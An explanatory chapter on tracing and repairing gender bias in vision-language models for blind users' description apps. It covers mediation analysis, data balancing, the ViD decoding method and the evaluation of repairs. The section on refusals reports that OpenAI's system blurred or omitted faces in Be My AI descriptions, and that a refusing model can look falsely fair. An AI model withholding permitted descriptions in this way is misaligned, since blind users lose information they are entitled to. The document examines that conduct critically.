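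## Tracing a gap to its cause and testing a repair

A developer can't tell from a measured gap alone what to change. If an app works less well for women because their photographs are darker, rebalancing its training data won't help them much, but turning on the flash might. It makes sense to first rule out causes that are easy to check, such as lighting, because they can produce the same gap as causes that are harder to check.

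### The order of diagnosis

Suppose an app correctly names the jobs of 90% of the men and 78% of the women in a set of photographs of clinic staff. The table lists five possible causes of this gap in the order a tester would normally check them.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| A fault in the test | Correct the labels, give both groups the same mix of jobs, calculate the margin of error | The gap disappears or could be chance |
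| Image quality | Compare only photographs that are equally sharp, bright and complete | The gap disappears |
| Missing content | Show the same uniform on different people | The model fails whoever wears it |
| A learned association | Use matched images that change only the person | The answer changes with the person |
| The product's prompts and rules | Send the same photographs to the underlying model without the app's instructions and filters | The gap appears only in the app |

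Missing content and learned associations are the easiest causes to confuse. A model that has rarely seen a midwife's uniform will fail to recognize it on anyone, but this produces a gender gap because a larger share of women than men are midwives. If the model calls a woman a nurse and a man a doctor when both wear the same coat, it is using apparent gender to infer the job. Example photographs can help with an unfamiliar object, as they did for canes and other disability objects, but they are unlikely to stop a model from treating a face as evidence of a job.

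Usually only the company behind an app can run the last check properly. The check takes very few resources, so the company's own testers may as well do it first.

A gap can also have several causes, so the tester should record how much of it remains after each step. In the example, correcting the labels might cut the gap from 12 points to 10, and comparing only sharp photographs might then cut it to 4. Image quality would explain half of the original gap. If tests with matched images also showed a stereotype, that stereotype might explain some of the remaining 4 points.

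### Locating a bias inside a model

When comparisons of matched images suggest a learned association, researchers with access to the model's internals can look for the part that carries it. One method, causal mediation analysis, estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Here, that step is a set of activations, the numbers that each layer computes and passes on.

1. Run the model on the original input and save its answer.
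2. Change one thing, for instance by masking the person in the photograph, then run the model again and save its activations.
3. Run the original input once more, but overwrite one component's activations with the saved ones.
4. Compare the answers. If overwriting that component reproduces most of the change, most of the effect passes through it.

Weng, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Images Speak Louder than Words*, applied this method to GLIP, a model that finds objects from a list in a picture. For each object, they compared how often GLIP wrongly reported it in images of men and in images of women, then added up the differences:

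bias = Σ |false positive rate for men − false positive rate for women|

On MS-COCO, with 66 objects, the score was 1.434, or about 2.2 percentage points per object. Splitting the images of each gender into random halves, to estimate how much of this was due to chance, gave scores of 0.278 for men and 0.359 for women. On a second dataset, PASCAL-SENTENCE, the score was 0.763 and the random halves gave 0.341 and 0.381, so chance may account for a large part of the score on that dataset.

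Masking the people in the images cut the MS-COCO score by 33%, while replacing words such as "man" and "woman" with "person" in the text cut it by 15%. On PASCAL-SENTENCE, the reductions were 13% and 6%. Overwriting activations in the image encoder alone reproduced about 53% of the effect of masking.

Weng and colleagues conclude that images contribute more to the bias than text. That is probably right for GLIP, but its text input was only a list of categories, which they acknowledge may have limited the text's effect. Masking a person also hides their clothes and anything in their hands, so gender may not explain the whole 33%.

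*Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) found the largest effects in the language layers instead. The researchers asked two questions about the same photograph, such as whether it showed a male nurse and whether it showed a female nurse. They then partly replaced one layer's activations for one question with those from the other. In the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5, the deepest language layer accounted for 65% of the effect of changing the question on FACET photographs, and the first language layer for 33%.

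The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Weng and colleagues changed both the picture and the text, whereas Zhao and colleagues changed only the question, and the effect of a question should appear mainly where a model processes language. Wording also mattered in InstructBLIP, where the image layers had almost no effect when the question named an occupation but the largest effect when it didn't. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* also notes that findings about language bias often conflict because the bias is hard to trace through a model.

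The image layers of LLaVA-1.5 accounted for 34% to 35% of the effect, which is hard to interpret because the model's image encoder never receives the question. Its activations should be identical for both questions, so swapping them should change nothing.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether repairs work best at the most sensitive layers, by weakening six layers of LLaVA-1.5 in turn. Weakening the layer with the second-largest effect in the first experiment changed the bias score by only 0.003, from a baseline of 0.326. Weakening an image layer with a much smaller effect in that experiment changed the score by 0.183. The correlation between a layer's sensitivity and its usefulness for repair was 0.33, but with only six layers the true value could be anywhere from about −0.66 to 0.90.

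Even the change of 0.183 may not be a real improvement, because a model can look less biased if it recognises less. Zhao and colleagues warn that weakening the image layers could have damaged the model's ability to recognise what is in an image, so that it answered "no" by default.

### When the image doesn't show someone's gender

Blind users may photograph people from behind or leave their heads out of the frame, so it matters what a model does when it can't tell someone's gender. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) generated images of faceless or obscured figures in 15 occupations and gave them to four open models.

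When asked what the person was doing, three of the models almost never mentioned gender. The fourth, a version of LLaVA, sometimes did, and labeled 80% of the delivery drivers men. When the researchers required the models to choose a gender, all four labeled hairdressers male in 88% to 97% of the images, although 92% of American hairdressers are women. They labeled nurses male in 33% to 58% of the images, although 87% of American nurses are women.

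The researchers then checked whether the activations for each patch of the picture were closer to words such as "woman" and "mother" or to "man" and "father". For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, the activations were closer to the female words in the middle layers, but this difference faded or reversed in the last layers. For firefighters, the activations stayed closer to the male words through the last layers.

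Marin-Llobet and colleagues tested whether the middle layers of Qwen2-VL affect its answer by removing a gender direction from the image activations at layer 16. This direction is the difference between the average embeddings of female and male words. Guesses of "female" fell from 65% to 30% for nurses and from 60% to 40% for preschool teachers. Each occupation had 20 images, so the drop for nurses was from 13 images to 6. In a separate test, adding a female direction turned male guesses into female ones, while adding a random direction did not.

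Erasing gender information from Qwen2-VL made it predict "male" more often, because that was its default. Erasing gender from a model therefore may not remove its bias.

The same internal pattern appeared, more weakly, in Qwen2-VL before instruction tuning, which suggests that later training strengthened a pattern created by pretraining. Such comparisons are rare, and this one covers only one model. It measures activations, so it doesn't show whether the descriptions users hear became more biased.

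The high rates of "male" guesses should also be read with some caution. One annotator checked that the generated figures showed no sign of gender, but if the generator gave most of them a man's build, "male" would sometimes be a reasonable guess. The follow-up used only ten real photographs per condition. Few apps force a model to guess, so these rates don't show how often a blind user would hear "man".

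### Balancing the training data

A direct way to weaken a learned association is to change the training data. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) wrote an algorithm that drops about 10% of the training pairs so that men and women appear about equally often, both overall and with each occupation.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 images of men, 20 of them nurses, and 1,000 images of women, 80 of them nurses. Dropping 60 of the female nurses and 60 men with other jobs leaves 940 images of each gender, with 20 nurses in each group.

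The researchers trained more than 150 CLIP models, then tried the method on a newer design, SigLIP. They showed SigLIP a photograph of a man and one of a woman and had it choose which person had a given occupation. For the most skewed occupation, the gap between how often it chose men and women fell from 38.8 to 29.9 percentage points on FairFace, which means a split of about 69 to 31 became about 65 to 35. On two other sets of photographs, the gap fell from 38.2 to 33.7 points and from 28.4 to 20.5.

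Balancing therefore helps, but most of the association remains. One reason may be that a model can still associate pilots with men indirectly, because cockpits resemble machines and machines appear with men elsewhere in the data. The researchers also balanced related words such as "computer" and "briefcase". This made the CLIP models less likely to favour "man" for images that gave no evidence of gender, but it reduced the improvement for occupations, probably because the algorithm couldn't meet all its targets at once.

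A developer can't fully replace this process with a short round of extra training. Using balanced data for the last 10% of training strongly affected the general preference for "man", but associations with occupations changed only gradually as more of the training used balanced data.

The main drawback is therefore that the model needs a new training run. In the CLIP models, balancing also improved image classification but made the models worse at matching images to captions, because it removed pictures of people. SigLIP did not get worse at this when the researchers first discarded pairs whose text and image matched poorly.

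But Hong and colleagues found that a similar filter removed images of women more often than images of men. Developers should therefore balance the data after filtering, though balancing by gender won't restore images of other groups that the filter removed. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues call data balancing insufficient on its own, and they tested only contrastive models.

### Repairs without retraining

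Weng and colleagues used their diagnosis of GLIP to design a repair that needs less computation. A face detector finds each face, a gender classifier labels it, and the system replaces it with a stock face of the other gender. GLIP then uses the average of the original and altered image features. This cut the bias score by 22% on MS-COCO and 9% on PASCAL-SENTENCE, while a similar change to the text cut the score by only 8% and 1%. The repair may work less well for people whom the classifier misgenders.

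ViD, which comes from much the same team as the activation-replacement study, works while a generative model writes its answer. It adjusts attention, the mechanism that sets how much each part of the input affects the next word, so that the answer depends more on the picture and less on learned language patterns. *ViD* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that bias on FACET falls by 14.7%, from 0.1142 to 0.0974, with less than 1% added delay.

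By the paper's formula, these scores are the share of gendered answers that name the wrong gender, so errors fell from about 11% to 10%. The formula pools men and women, so it can't show whether a gap between them narrowed. In another of the paper's tables, where higher scores are better, LLaVA improves from 0.9274 to 0.9928 on FACET. If that is the same scale reversed, errors fell by 90%, which is hard to reconcile with 14.7%.

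ViD also made LLaVA miss more objects, which would matter to a blind user. On POPE, a test of whether a named object is in the picture, the share of objects it missed rose from 18% to 24%, even though its accuracy rose slightly, from 82.6% to 83.1%.

Developers can also change the example descriptions in a prompt. In *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) gave six models up to eight examples showing only men, only women or equal numbers of both. In one test, the models had to choose "his" or "her" for a person at work. Without examples, MiniCPM's error rate was 27.5 points higher for women than for men, but with eight examples of women, it was 27.2 points higher for men.

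Adding examples of one gender changed the gap mainly by increasing errors for the other. In a related test, one model was wrong about 85.5% of women when its examples showed only men, and 9.7% when they showed only women. A developer who adds examples of women to help them may therefore mostly increase the app's errors for men.

The effect on captions was much smaller. For Phi-3.5, the error rate was 1.9 points higher for women after eight examples of men and 2.1 points higher for men after eight examples of women. Even with eight balanced examples, it was 0.75 points higher for women, a larger gap than the 0.09 points without any examples. But examples roughly doubled the captions' similarity to human-written ones, so a developer might reasonably want them. CLIPScore hardly changed whichever gender the examples showed, so a team that tracks only this score would miss the shift in bias.

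Automatically choosing examples that resemble the user's photograph didn't help, because the available examples showed more men. Replacing the example photographs with generated images often reduced the gap in captions that named a gender, usually by less than half a point. It also made most models name a gender less often.

| Repair | Measured change | Cost or side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced training data, SigLIP | Largest occupation gap on FairFace, 38.8 to 29.9 points | A new training run |
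| Averaged faces, GLIP | Bias score on MS-COCO, 1.434 to 1.118 | Detection precision down from 46.6 to 46.2 |
| ViD | Wrong gender on FACET, 11.4% to 9.7% | LLaVA missed more objects |
| Eight balanced examples, Phi-3.5 | Caption gap, 0.09 to 0.75 points | A longer prompt |

The studies measured different things, so the table can't rank the repairs.

### Changing the product

Some repairs don't change the model. If poor photographs cause the gap, the app can help people take better ones. Microsoft's *Seeing AI app is now available in the iOS App Store* describes spoken hints for fitting a whole page into the picture, and beeps that speed up as the camera gets closer to a barcode. According to Be My Eyes' *Using Be My AI*, the app turns on the flash in low light and prompts the user for another picture when it can't get the necessary information.

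Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much such guidance narrows gaps between groups. It could widen a gap if, for example, people with unsteady hands find the instructions harder to follow. Testers should therefore count how many attempts each group needs and how often its members give up, as well as checking the final answers.

An app can also show how likely its description is to be right. The newsletter article *Blind users can use AI models as virtual mirrors* suggests certainty scores for people who can't check a description themselves. These would help only if they were accurate, and models in the Copenhagen study gave some of their most confident answers to the hardest questions. The scores would also have to be equally accurate for every group. If answers marked "fairly sure" were right 95% of the time for photographs of men but 80% for photographs of women, the label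 would lead users to trust descriptions of women too much. When certainty is low, the app can offer a call to a person, as Be My AI does with its option to call a sighted volunteer.

Users may want different things from the same picture, so developers can let them choose what descriptions of people include. One setting might give only clothing and actions, another might add visible features such as hair and skin tone, and a third might include apparent gender and age. These settings don't address what the person in the photograph would want. Stereotypes can still affect the answers under any setting, so testers should check each one separately.

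### Refusing to describe race, gender or faces

Some companies deal with the problem by having the app omit details such as gender or facial appearance. An app that never mentions gender can't misgender anyone, and one that never describes faces reveals less about strangers who didn't agree to be described. Bennett (2021) notes that some popular sources consider it appropriate to mention race, gender or disability if the person has willingly shared that information. An app usually can't determine whether a stranger has done so.

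However, refusing to describe people deprives blind users of information that sighted people get by looking. In September 2023, OpenAI's system was blurring faces or leaving them out of descriptions in Be My AI. Be My Eyes explained in *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023) that this made it harder for blind people to check their own appearance or enjoy family photographs. It was asking for basic descriptions, not the ability to identify strangers. Even imperfect descriptions can be valuable. Xie and colleagues found that Be My AI helped users understand who was in a picture, despite its errors about age and gender.

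Two well-known apps have drawn the line in different places:

- **Be My AI:** Be My Eyes allows descriptions of pictures with faces, but the app can't identify people or give detailed information about them. In Illinois it doesn't describe faces at all, because of a state law on biometric data. The company believes its descriptions are legal but wants to avoid the risk of litigation. Its help page calls the 2008 law 15 years old, so this policy probably dates from about 2023 and may have changed.
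- **Seeing AI:** On Apple's *Seeing AI* page in the App Store, Microsoft offers estimates of a person's age, gender and expression. The offer was still there in a copy of the listing on ClickYourApp's *Seeing AI* page in June 2026. Users can also save photographs of friends and coworkers so that the app recognises them later.

In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw guesses about gender, age and emotion from its general face-analysis service because of the risks, but would keep them for controlled accessibility uses such as Seeing AI. In making this exception, Microsoft recognised that blind users have more to gain from such guesses than most customers do, but the exception doesn't make the guesses more accurate.

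A refusal can itself create a gap. Under the Illinois rule, blind people in Illinois get less from the app than those in a neighbouring state. Refusals can also make a model look fairer than it is. In one of the attention settings tested for ViD, the bias score was almost perfect (0.9995), but the model named a gender for only 9% of the images.

A better default than refusing would be to describe visible features when the user asks, say when something is unclear, and apply the same rule to everyone. Identifying strangers is a separate matter because it threatens their privacy much more and isn't needed for a basic description.

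### Testing the repair

Developers need to test a repair on new photographs, because they may have fitted it to the photographs that revealed the problem. They should run the old and new versions of the whole app on the new photographs and measure the gap as before, with its margin of error. They also need to measure accuracy for each group, including groups the repair wasn't meant to help.

The invented figures below show why measuring the gap alone isn't enough. An app serves group A better than group B, and its developers try two repairs. They have 1,000 new photographs from each of three groups.

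| | Before | First repair | Second repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A correct | 92% | 82% | 92% |
| Group B correct | 80% | 80% | 87% |
| Gap between A and B, in points | 12 ± 3.0 | 2 ± 3.4 | 5 ± 2.7 |
| Average of A and B | 86% | 81% | 89.5% |
| Group C correct | 85% | 84% | 79% |

The first repair nearly closes the gap, but it does so by making the app worse for group A, with no average improvement for group B. The remaining two-point gap could be due to chance.

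The second repair leaves a larger gap, but it helps group B without hurting group A. It isn't ready to release, because it makes the app 6 points worse for group C. A developer who tested only groups A and B would have missed that drop.

Running both versions on the same photographs also gives a more precise estimate of the change. Suppose the second repair corrected 100 of group B's wrong answers and spoiled 30 of its right ones. If g answers improved and l got worse among n photographs, the change is (g − l)/n, with a margin of error of about:

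1.96 × √( g + l − (g − l)²/n ) / n

That is an improvement of 7 points, plus or minus 2.2. The developers should also read the 30 spoiled answers, because a new error in reading a medicine label could matter more than several better descriptions of mugs.

Developers should repeat the test after every model update, including a supplier's. Be My AI sends its photographs to OpenAI, so a change at OpenAI could alter the descriptions even if Be My Eyes changed nothing. In 2023, Be My Eyes warned users that work on face descriptions might temporarily break the app or make it refuse some images.

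Developers can compare versions of an app over several years by testing each one on the same set of photographs. They also need a new set for each version. If scores keep rising on the old photographs but not on the new ones, the developers have probably tuned the app to the old ones.
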